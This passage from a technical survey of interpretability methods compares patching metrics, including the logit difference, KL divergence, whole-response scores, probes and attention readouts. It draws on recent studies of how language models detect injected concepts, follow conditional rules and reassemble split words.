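Only the logit difference detected both opposing heads in all four combinations of corruption method and altered names, which is good evidence for preferring it on this task. But no combination detected more than eight of the 26 heads in the known circuit, so even with a better metric, researchers still need several altered prompts and path patching.

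The advantage of the logit difference is less clear on another task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected five helpful heads using the logit difference, four using KL divergence and three using probability. They found an opposing head only with KL divergence. Using noise instead of token replacement again produced a mostly different set of heads. They concluded that researchers should generally avoid probability, and that KL divergence is a reasonable alternative to the logit difference.

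### Patches that break the model

A metric that compares two answers can improve when a patch damages the model. In the corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, and indiscriminate damage tends to make that answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference then rises as if the patch had restored something.

Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" a probability of 0.5 and "Mary" 0.03, and the clean run gives the reverse. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is about −2.8 in the corrupted run and +2.8 in the clean run. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that all of its roughly 50,000 tokens become equally likely, the logit difference is 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5, even though the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 0.03 to 0.00002.

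Checking the log probability of each answer separately distinguishes a patch that switches the answer, which raises "Mary" and lowers "John", from one that breaks the model, which lowers both. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both log probabilities alongside the logit difference for 160 prompt pairs in Qwen3-4B. *Test, then Route* (2026) instead counts a patch as a flip only if the two answers keep a minimum share of the total probability.

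This weakness and the advantage described earlier come from the same property. The logit difference doesn't depend on the combined probability of the two answers, so it leaves out components that raise both, but it also can't reveal a patch that lowers both.

### Answers longer than one token

A logit difference compares two tokens, but many behaviours can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens. For example, a model can refuse a request in many ways, and no single word distinguishes verse from prose.

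The simplest solution is to score only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names that take up several tokens. This works if the first tokens differ and settle the rest of the answer. Numbers often don't meet this condition, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, scores the whole answer $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

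At each step, the model receives the earlier tokens of the answer being tested instead of its own predictions (teacher forcing). The metric is $S$ for the original answer minus $S$ for the alternative. When both answers are one token long, this equals the logit difference.

Summing token log-probabilities usually gives a longer answer a lower score because the sum has more terms. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens when it measures a model's confidence in an answer. In patching, comparing an answer's scores before and after the patch cancels the initial length penalty, but the patch can still change more terms in a longer answer.

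Another option is to add up the probabilities of many acceptable completions, as *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does for completions that fit each reading of an idiom. The total doesn't depend on one exact wording, but it can't fall below zero, the same limit that hid head 11.10.

### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended the whole-answer score to long, open-ended responses. Their method starts with two prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to discuss time in prose and the same request in verse. The model writes a response to each. The researchers then run the prose prompt with one attention head's output taken from the verse prompt and calculate

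$$\log P(\text{verse response}) - \log P(\text{prose response})$$

The patched model only assigns probabilities to the two existing responses and doesn't write a new one, so nobody has to judge a new text for each head. The formula doesn't subtract the score without a patch, but that score is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change their ranking.

They used the method on three behaviours, with 50 pairs of prompts for each:

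- For refusal, one prompt asks for instructions to plant a flower and the other for instructions to plant a bomb.
- For sycophancy, the user asks for a critique of a haiku and says either that they love it or that they hate it.
- For style, the system prompt asks for prose or verse.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether the ranking was useful by steering the top-ranked heads, which means changing their outputs to produce the desired behaviour. They used three language models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, three steering methods and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it received full marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent, which guards against crediting heads whose steering merely damages the model's output.

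| How the researchers chose the heads | Average steering success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching with the whole-response score | 40% |
| Attribution patching with the same score | 40% |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Setting each head to zero, with the same score | 26% |

In the last row, setting a head's output to zero and scoring the same two responses did no better than choosing heads at random. The success of patching therefore depends on what replaces the head's output as well as on the metric.

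Results also vary widely around the average. For verse in Qwen1.5-14B with one steering method, choosing heads by probe succeeded 45% of the time, while choosing them by patching succeeded 20% of the time. Sycophancy was so easy to steer on the original prompts that changing a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded 10% to 30% of the time for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

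These results show that the whole-response score can find heads that are useful for steering, and few metrics have been tested this way. They don't show what each head does. A head that detects a harmful request and a head that turns this detection into a refusal could both raise the probability of the refusal, so both would rank highly. Teacher forcing also makes the score harder to interpret. After a line of verse, the model can predict more verse from the text alone, so patching a head may affect the opening words much more than the rest.

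### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The logit difference is still the default metric. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses it to study when a model starts a citation, comparing the logit of an opening square bracket with that of a full stop. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the logit difference as often more informative than the probability of one token.

Some of the new work supports the case against using probability as the metric. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, found that models gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of its examples. Changes in probability were negligible on those examples, but changes on a logarithmic scale were still measurable. The same condition hid head 11.10 in an older model on a different task.

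Two papers from 2026 do not follow this advice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses differences in probability. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* divides the fall in an answer's probability by the probability that remains, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.05 scores 17. A fall to 0.005 would score 179, although the probability drops by only 4.5 more percentage points. Zhang and Nanda had found a similar problem with a metric for arithmetic in GPT-J, where dividing by a tiny probability produced extremely sharp peaks. The chain-of-thought paper plots the logarithm of its score, which slows the growth.

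Other researchers have adapted the logit difference to tasks with more than two answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the original level. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, compare the correct answer with the strongest competing token. They add Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, to check whether the rest of the distribution also moves towards that of the clean run.

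Most of these works adopt the earlier advice without testing it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* does include a test, on the internal changes that make a model refuse or comply. It takes the logit difference at every token where the steered and unsteered models would choose different words, and compares this with a "directional" KL metric:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{corrupted}} \| P_{\text{patched}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \| P_{\text{patched}})$$

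On the directional metric, a patch scores highly only if it moves the distribution away from the corrupted run and towards the clean one. The first term alone would also reward a patch that moves the distribution away from both runs. The directional metric and the logit difference led to circuits of nearly the same quality in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The directional metric did marginally better or worse depending on how many tokens it excluded, and the logit difference remained the main metric because it was better established. The similar quality of the circuits supports the logit difference as an adequate choice but doesn't show that it is better.

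When two metrics select different components, the model may still have only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. Even repeated extractions on the same kind of input selected different connections, but the resulting circuits performed the same computation. Some of the disagreement between metrics could be of this kind, so it is worth testing each list of components on the prompts used to find the other before treating the two as rival explanations.

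## Experiments that score two parts of a behaviour separately

Splitting a behaviour into parts and scoring each one also gets more information from a model's answer. If a model has to notice something and then name it, one score can count how often it notices and another how often it gives the right name. Both are output metrics, but each could also be called a mechanism-specific metric if it changes when a patch disturbs one particular step but not when a patch disturbs the others.

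The best examples come from research on whether language models can report changes to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by injecting concepts. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. While the vector was being added, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

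Lindsey gave each reply a single score, counting it as a success only if it made sense, claimed to detect an injected thought and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect a thought.

Replies can fail for different reasons, though. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept influenced the reply without the model reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the opposite failure in Qwen3 235B, which often claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept. In 75% of those cases it guessed "apple". A single score counts both kinds of reply as failures, so it can't show which step a patch has disturbed.

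### Detecting and naming an injected concept

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with four rates. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37, usually with 100 trials per concept. They used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the replies.

| Rate | What it counts | When |
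|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Replies that claim to notice an injected thought | With an injection |
| False positive rate | Replies that claim to notice an injected thought | Without an injection |
| Introspection rate | Replies that claim to notice a thought and name the right concept | With an injection |
| Forced identification rate | Replies that name the right concept | With an injection, after a prefilled "yes" |

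To measure the last rate, forced identification, the researchers prefill the start of the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", so the model only has to complete the sentence. Without the prefill, a model that answers "no" normally doesn't go on to name the concept, even if it could. A component that only makes the model less willing to say "yes" should therefore lower the detection and introspection rates but leave the forced identification rate unchanged.

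A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate. In trials with an injection, the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which hasn't had the later training that makes it an assistant, claimed to notice a thought about 40% of the time, and the assistant version did so 38% of the time. In trials without an injection, the assistant version's rate fell to 0% but the base version's was 42%, so the base version's claims aren't evidence that it detected the injections.

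Even with a false positive rate of zero, the injection itself could push the model towards "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But when Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts at layer 30 and the highest strength they tested, Qwen3 235B claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they relied on, the detection rate was higher than the rates for these control questions, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain all the detections.

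### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues then looked for the components behind each rate. In the injected run, they replaced each MLP layer's output, one layer at a time, with its average from uninjected runs. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into an uninjected one. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

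To look inside the MLP layers, they used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP layer's computation with a large set of learned features. They describe two groups of features:

- Gate features promote the answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and an injection in either direction along the concept vector suppresses them. The top gate, in layer 45, responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no".
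- Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. They are most common just after the injection layer. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and other general features of informal text.

The researchers reset each group to its uninjected values during injected runs, which is a form of noising. The table shows the results for 100 randomly chosen concepts.

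| Features reset | Detection rate | Forced identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Both groups matter for detection, so the detection rate alone wouldn't distinguish them, much as the output didn't distinguish D from G in the invented example. Forced identification distinguishes them, but only by degree. Resetting the gates removes 74% of detection and 20% of identification. Resetting the evidence carriers removes 64% of detection and 34% of identification, which makes sense if some of them carry information that identifies the concept.

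The second score also helps rule out general damage. The judge counts an incoherent reply as a failure to detect, so a patch that broke the model would also lower the detection rate. But the patched model named the concept 46% of the time, which a broken model couldn't do.

Denoising gave weaker results. Copying the gates' injected values into an uninjected run raised detection to at most 25.1%, and copying all the evidence carriers raised it to only about 10.5%. That is low for features that are supposed to switch off the gates. Other inputs may also be needed, or the transcoders may miss part of the computation. The direct evidence that the carriers suppress the gates comes from a metric inside the model, the top gate's activation, which roughly doubled when all the carriers were reset.

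The researchers chose the gates by how strongly each feature directly pushes the logits towards "no" and away from "yes". Any features chosen by their direct effect on the logits might affect detection, so the researchers also reset the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes". This made no meaningful difference, which suggests that a feature's direct contribution to the answer is a poor guide to its causal importance here.

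### How separate the two steps are

Macar and colleagues conclude that naming relies on largely distinct mechanisms in later layers that overlap only weakly with those for detection. Their results support a more modest claim, because removing the evidence carriers also removes a third of naming, and neither group of features matters more for naming than for detection. Detection is highest when they inject at middle layers, while forced identification keeps rising towards the late layers. But as they point out, a vector added just before the output can push the model to say "bread" without any recognition.

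Lederman and Mahowald provide some of the missing evidence by changing the experiment instead of the components. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". They replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread". In Qwen3 235B, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, still with no false positives. Naming gained more than detection at every layer. In another experiment, they stopped the injection just before the reply. Detection barely changed, but for injections at middle or late layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often.

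These results make it more plausible that detection and naming are separate steps. They also suggest that naming scores partly measure how strongly the vector still pushes the model towards a word while it writes. The rates aren't comparable with those of Macar and colleagues, because Lederman and Mahowald leave incoherent replies out of the total instead of counting them as failures.

The detection rate also depends on both whether the model notices an injection and how readily it reports one. Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's residual stream, and injected concepts at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. If so, the original model often had the information to detect the injection but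 didn't report it.

### Whether and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, split a similar task differently. Their prompt lists ten labelled words. They inject a concept vector at one of these words, or at none, and ask the model which position changed. They take the model's answer to be whichever of the ten labels or "none" has the highest logit at the first output position, so they don't need a judge.

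The researchers tested Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with digits, letters and number words as labels, in order and shuffled. On average, the models named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. These figures are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. Without an injection, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" almost 90% of the time, but Llama only 63%.

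The researchers looked for two kinds of attention heads, using a different score for each:

- Gate heads affect whether the model names any position. The researchers trained a selection procedure to find 32 middle-layer heads that together changed the preference for any position over "none" as much as possible.
- Router heads affect which position the model names. The researchers reset one head at a time to its uninjected output and measured the drop in correct-position accuracy. One or two heads in a later layer of each model stood out.

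They selected gate heads separately for denoising and noising, and only about half of the heads appear in both sets. Denoising the gate heads closed 60% to 86% of the gap in position reports between uninjected and injected runs, depending on the model. Noising them closed 85% to 94% of the gap in the other direction. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects on the validation data.

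The score for router heads counts "none" as an error, so a pure gate head could score as a router head. Suppose a model names the right position in 60 of 100 trials. A head that turns 20 of those answers into "none" lowers accuracy by 20 points, and so does a head that turns them into wrong positions.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the main parts of the gate heads' response to the injection. The share of trials in which Gemma named any position fell from 84.5% to 14.2%, and its correct-position accuracy fell from 83.7% to 13.5%. The drop in accuracy alone would make the gate heads look like excellent routers, but when Gemma did name a position, it was right about 99% of the time before the change and 95% afterwards. The equivalent figures are 86% and 85% for Llama, and 97% and 75% for Qwen.

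Accuracy among the trials with a position report would therefore have been a more specific score for router heads. But a patch also changes which trials produce a report. If only the easiest ones still do, accuracy can stay high even though the patch has damaged the routing.

### Crossed patches

Zou and colleagues addressed the problem with another experiment. Into an otherwise uninjected run, they patched the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different position. If the router heads only affected whether the model reports something, the model should name the position from their source run no more often than a position injected in neither run. If the gate heads determined which position the model names, it should name the one injected in their source run.

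| Answer, as a share of all trials | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Position from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

The answer mostly follows the router heads. This is strong evidence that these heads carry information about the position, and the evidence doesn't depend on how the researchers selected them. In Llama, the answer matches the gate heads' position no more often than an unrelated one. In Qwen and Gemma, it matches the gate heads' position more than twice as often as an unrelated one, so their gate heads may carry a little information about position too.

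The result is less clear-cut than the first two rows suggest, because the answer can also be one of eight other positions. The router heads' position accounted for 76% of Qwen's position reports, 66% of Gemma's and only 51% of Llama's. Llama often outputs a position even without an injection, which probably explains many of its other reports. The effect also varied with the labels. In Gemma, the router heads' position made up 62.8% of answers when the labels were digits in order, the setting the researchers used to select the heads, but only 14.9% when they were shuffled number words. It was still more common than the gate heads' position in every combination of model and labels.

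A second set of patches tested which heads control whether the model reports a position at all. The researchers again started with an uninjected run and supplied each group of heads with either injected or uninjected outputs.

| Heads with injected outputs | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (unmodified run) | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
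| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model named any position. The gate heads have a much larger effect than the router heads. In Qwen and Gemma, the two groups together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so the router heads matter more when the gate heads are in their injected state.

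Noising showed the same division of roles. In an injected run, resetting the gate heads raised the rate of "none" answers in Gemma from 24% to 74%, even though the researchers continued to supply the router heads with injected outputs. The model therefore had the position information but usually didn't report it. Resetting only the router heads raised the rate to 38%. The concern about their original score was therefore partly justified, because some of the accuracy lost when a router head is reset comes from extra "none" answers. For this reason, Zou and colleagues describe the two roles as main contributions rather than completely separate functions.

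### How the two introspection studies compare

Both teams found components that control whether a model reports an injection, and resetting those components suppressed the report more than it removed the information about the injection. Gemma 3 27B could still often name the concept after a prefilled "yes", and the smaller models' router heads could still indicate a position. Since the teams used different models and tasks, the shared result is good evidence that detecting and reporting an internal change involves more than one step.

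However, the two groups use "gate" differently. In Macar and colleagues' work, gate features are active by default and promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. Zou and colleagues define gate heads only by their effect on the answer, which could come from promoting a position or from no longer promoting "none".

The two teams also studied different components, and their results are compatible. Macar and colleagues found that MLP layers matter most. None of the 50 attention heads with the largest estimated effects meaningfully improved a probe's prediction of which concepts the model would detect. Zou and colleagues studied only attention heads. Their task requires attention, because the injection affects a single word and the model answers at the end of the prompt.

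Zou and colleagues object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation, because a transcoder is trained separately to approximate it. Attention heads are part of the model itself, but a set of 32 heads is harder to interpret than a transcoder feature that responds to text before the word "no".

Scoring with a judge lets the model answer in its own words but may introduce systematic errors, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring by first-token logits avoids these errors and prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own reply. But one of the eleven permitted answers always scores highest, even if the model would otherwise have given a different answer. For one set of concepts with digits in order, the correct label scored highest in 69% of Llama's trials, but its average probability was only 40%. The remaining probability may have been divided between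 other labels and words outside the list.

### Testing a condition and choosing an answer

Following a conditional rule also has two parts. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar study rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The model has to test the condition and then choose the corresponding word.

They started with a prompt in which the number is above 5 and the answer is "dog". They then copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from three other prompts. Two of these use a swapped rule, which says to output "cat" if the number is greater than 5 and "dog" otherwise.

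| Source prompt | Condition | Its own answer | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Lower number and swapped rule | False | dog | cat | dog |

The fourth column depends on the rule in the original prompt. If the patch supplies only the information that the condition is false, later layers still apply the original rule and produce "cat". The first source prompt gives the same result either way, so only the other two, where the condition and the answer lead to different words, can separate the two steps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts about who loves what work in the same way.

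In Gemma 3 4B, the results changed abruptly between layers 22 and 23. At layers 20 to 22, the swapped rule alone never changed the answer, but the swapped rule and the lower number together changed it at least 97% of the time. These layers therefore carry the condition. From layer 23, the swapped rule alone changed the answer 99% of the time, and the two together never did. The researchers found a layer that carries the condition in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, with the rule in six languages. It met their preset criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language.

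The exception arose because the researchers selected each layer using only the lower number. In Qwen3 8B, this prompt changes the answer at least 95% of the time from layer 23 onwards, but the answer word doesn't take over until layer 30. The peak used to select a layer can therefore fall where the condition is already fading. This happened with the Tamil prompts, which narrowly missed the criterion at the selected layer but met it at layer 23.

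To exclude patches that break the model, the researchers count a changed answer only if "dog" and "cat" together hold at least 0.30 of the probability. If a patch leaves "dog" with 0.02 and "cat" with 0.03, the change doesn't count, even though "cat" is now more likely than "dog". Under this rule, patching in a random vector of matching size changed the answer only about 2% of the time. A counted change doesn't show that the model is confident in the new answer, because other words can still hold up to 70% of the probability.

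*Test, then Route* also reports a search for a separate mechanism that chooses the answer. At the layer where the answer word takes over, the researchers trained a single direction so that patching it would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". It worked on every held-out example in all three models. But when they applied the same direction to a rule with "fox" and "owl", it worked at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the direction carried over to Tamil and Chinese prompts that kept the words "dog" and "cat". It therefore seems to represent those particular words, and not the general step of matching conditions to answers that the perfect score on "dog" and "cat" alone would have suggested.

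## Experiments that measure the effect inside the model

Researchers can score detection and naming separately because the model's answer shows both. Some other steps don't change the answer. In the invented model that flags prices, detecting a price doesn't change the output unless the prompt also contains the instruction to flag it. Researchers have to measure a step like this from the model's internal states, for example with a probe.

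### Using a probe as the metric

Suppose a researcher wants to know which components help the model detect a price. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and position to read from. It must come after the components under test, because a patch can't affect anything earlier. It must also come before the step that acts on the price, because otherwise the score will reflect that step too.
2. Collect the states at that place on prompts with and without a price, and train a probe to tell them apart. Keep these prompts out of the patching experiment, so that the probe can't score well just by having memorised them.
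3. Record the probe score and the logit difference in the clean run and the corrupted run.
4. Patch one component at a time, let everything after it recompute, and record both numbers again.
5. Convert each number into a recovery, and compare the two.

If the probe outputs a probability, it's better to use the raw score it is computed from, because the probe's probability saturates near 0 and 1, as a token's probability does.

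How well a probe works can depend on the layer and the kind of text. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words into two pieces and trained a probe to predict whether Llama 2 7B would reassemble them. They kept all the splits of a word in the same set, either training or test. At layer 2, the probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time, although leaving out the middle 60% of cases had made the task easier. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. A probe trained on isolated words also worked on words in sentences at layer 2, with a score of 91%. In deeper layers, where the surrounding text has more influence, it did much worse than a probe trained on sentences.

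Using separate prompts may matter less for very simple probes. In *Weight Patching*, a study of how models follow instructions, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the difference between two average states as their direction. They found highly similar patterns of important components whether they extracted the direction from the prompts they patched or from different ones. A direction made from averages can memorise little about individual prompts, so this result may not hold for larger probes.

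### Comparing the probe with the output

The table shows what each combination suggests in a denoising experiment.

| Probe score | Output | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | The component supplies the signal, and restoring it is enough to bring back the answer |
| Recovers | Doesn't recover | The component supplies the signal, but a later step is still corrupted, a later component cancels the change, or the model doesn't use what the probe reads |
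| Doesn't recover | Recovers | The component acts after the probe, or affects the answer by a route that the probe misses |
| Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | The component has no role in the difference between these prompts, or it needs another component restored with it |

Even when patching a component restores both the signal measured by the probe and the model's answer, the signal may not be what changed the answer. The component could write the signal and also affect the answer by another route, so testing whether the model uses the signal requires a separate experiment.

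Running the experiment in both directions also helps. In the invented model, with a probe for the price, denoising the instruction component G changes neither the output score nor the probe score, so G looks uninvolved. Noising G lowers the output score but not the probe score, which shows that G matters to the answer but not to detecting the price.

### The algebra of a linear probe

A linear probe computes its score from the residual stream $x$ at one position:

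$$m = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is the direction that the probe learned and $b$ is a constant. Before normalisation, $x$ is a sum, so a patch that changes the output of component $c$ by $\Delta o_c$ changes the score by

$$\Delta m = w \cdot \Delta o_c + \sum_{j \text{ after } c} w \cdot \Delta o_j$$

The first term is the component's direct effect. The second is its indirect effect, which arises because later components read the altered stream and change their outputs. A component that writes only at an earlier position has no direct effect on $m$ and can influence it only through attention heads.

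The researcher can calculate direct effects from the saved clean and corrupted states, but needs a patched run to measure indirect effects. The direct effects of the embedding and all the components add up exactly to the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, because the changes in their outputs add up to the change in $x$. The constant $b$ and the length of $w$ cancel out of the recovery.

In one example, the stream has two dimensions, and a probe has $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$. Heads A and B write to the stream before the MLP layer M.

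| Source | Corrupted output | Clean output | Direct effect on $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Head A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Head B | (0, 0) | (1, −2) | 0 |
| MLP M | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |

The corrupted stream is (0, 1), which gives $m = 0$, and the clean stream is (3, −1), which gives $m = 4$. Suppose M produces half its clean output when only one of the heads is in its clean state.

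- Denoising A adds 3 directly and 0.5 through M, so $m = 3.5$ and the recovery is 0.875.
- Denoising B adds nothing directly but 0.5 through M, so the recovery is 0.125.
- Denoising M adds 1, so the recovery is 0.25.

The direct effects add up to 4, the full gap. The three recoveries add up to 1.25, because M's contribution counts once when the researcher patches M and again when they patch the heads that feed it. Recoveries from separate patches are therefore not shares of the signal, even though the probe is linear.

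Suppose the clean logit difference is +3, the corrupted one is −3, and denoising head A raises it only to −2.4. The output recovery is 0.6 / 6 = 0.1. Denoising A restores most of the signal but little of the behaviour, so the next components to test are those after the probe. If denoising a head there raises the logit difference to +1.8, its output recovery is 0.8, but its probe recovery is exactly 0.

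Some studies use cosine similarity, which divides $w \cdot x$ by the lengths of both vectors, so the effects of separate components no longer sum to the total effect. If $w = (1, 0)$ and the stream is $(3, 4)$, the similarity is 0.6. A component that writes $(0, -4)$ adds nothing in the direction of $w$, but it raises the similarity to 1 by cancelling the stream's second coordinate. A component can therefore raise the similarity by erasing other information instead of adding the signal.

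### Where the Name Movers attend

An attention weight can serve as an internal readout without a probe. Zhang and Nanda used one to explain why two ways of corrupting the prompt gave different results in the indirect object task. After each corruption, they restored the S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The recovery in the logit difference was 1.04 when they had replaced the second "John" with "Mary", but only 0.49 when they had added noise to that "John" instead.

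The output alone leaves two explanations for the lower figure. The S-Inhibition Heads might account for only half of the effect, or the noise might have damaged something else that the answer depends on. The Name Movers' attention supports the second explanation. On clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of these heads' attention from the final position goes to the correct name. Replacing the second name preserves this pattern but swaps the roles of the two names. Noise leaves the attention split between the names, at 0.26 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads returns the attention pattern almost to normal after a replacement but not after noise.

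This means that at least part of the damage occurs before or while the Name Movers compute where to attend. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise sends further corrupted information into these heads. That information can't come from the positions of the first "John" or "Mary", because each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and both names come before the noised word. The damage must enter through the final position, where the heads form their queries, or through the noised word and those after it, but the attention weights don't show which.

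### Similarity to the intact word

Busigin and Pinter used patching to study detokenization, the process by which a model reassembles a word from the pieces its tokenizer split it into. They took English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them artificially. They then compared an internal state with a reference, the state the model computes for the intact word, instead of using a probe.

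They measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece of the split word and the state of the intact word, both read at the second-to-last layer (layer 30, counting from zero). The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", and 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". The model had evidently reconstructed "poor" much better than "error".

To find the responsible components, they copied states from a successful split into a failed one. They measured similarity to the successful word, so a patch from "poor" into "error" scored highly if the model began to represent "poor". They used two kinds of pairs, with more than 6,000 of each.

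| Pair | Example | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last piece | po·or and err·or | 53% | less than 28% |
| Same first piece | fo·lder and fo·od | 1% | 53% |

When the first pieces differ, attention has to carry the difference to the last piece. When they match, attention has almost no difference to carry, and the outcome depends on how the MLP processes the last piece. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines that signal with the second piece.

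The internal metric separated these two jobs only when the two kinds of pair were compared, because layer 30 comes after both components and either one can change the score. Measurements at layer 1 help to explain the 1% figure. Patching the most important head changed almost nothing for pairs with the same first piece, because its outputs for the two words had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.144 for words with different first pieces.

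The study also shows that a readout can miss a mechanism. Three heads in layer 1 together closed 39% of the gap for pairs with the same last piece. Nearly all of the effect came from the values they copied, and patching their attention patterns had a negligible effect. Attention weights, which were informative about the Name Movers, would therefore have revealed very little here. The heads' direct contribution was also small, as their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Much of the conversion of this small signal into a word happens in the MLP, so a metric that counted only direct effects would probably underrate the heads.

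Busigin and Pinter then checked whether the patches changed the model's predictions as well as its internal states. They used three output metrics to compare the next-token predictions for the patched word with those for the intact word.

| Patch | Same top token | Overlap of top five tokens | KL divergence | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention, same last piece | 42% | 46% | 60% | 53% |
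| Attention output from an unrelated word | 1% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Layer 1 MLP, same first piece | 40% | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| MLP output from an unrelated word | 2% | 6% | 12% | 12% |

Each percentage is the share of the gap closed. The internal metric falls within the range of the output metrics, which differ more from one another than it does from any of them, so it wasn't necessary for these two patches. Part of this agreement is expected because the internal metric uses states from layer 30, which is close to the output. Similarity at that layer tracked KL divergence better than at any other layer, with a rank correlation of −0.86. But the comparison covers only patches already selected using the internal metric, so the table doesn't show that the output metrics would have ranked all the components in the same order.

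In control runs, a state from an unrelated word closed 8% to 12% of the internal gap, so closing 5% of it is not evidence that a component contributes to recovery. Busigin and Pinter also patched layer 1 attention between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted metric, which suggests that the large effect is specific to reassembling words.

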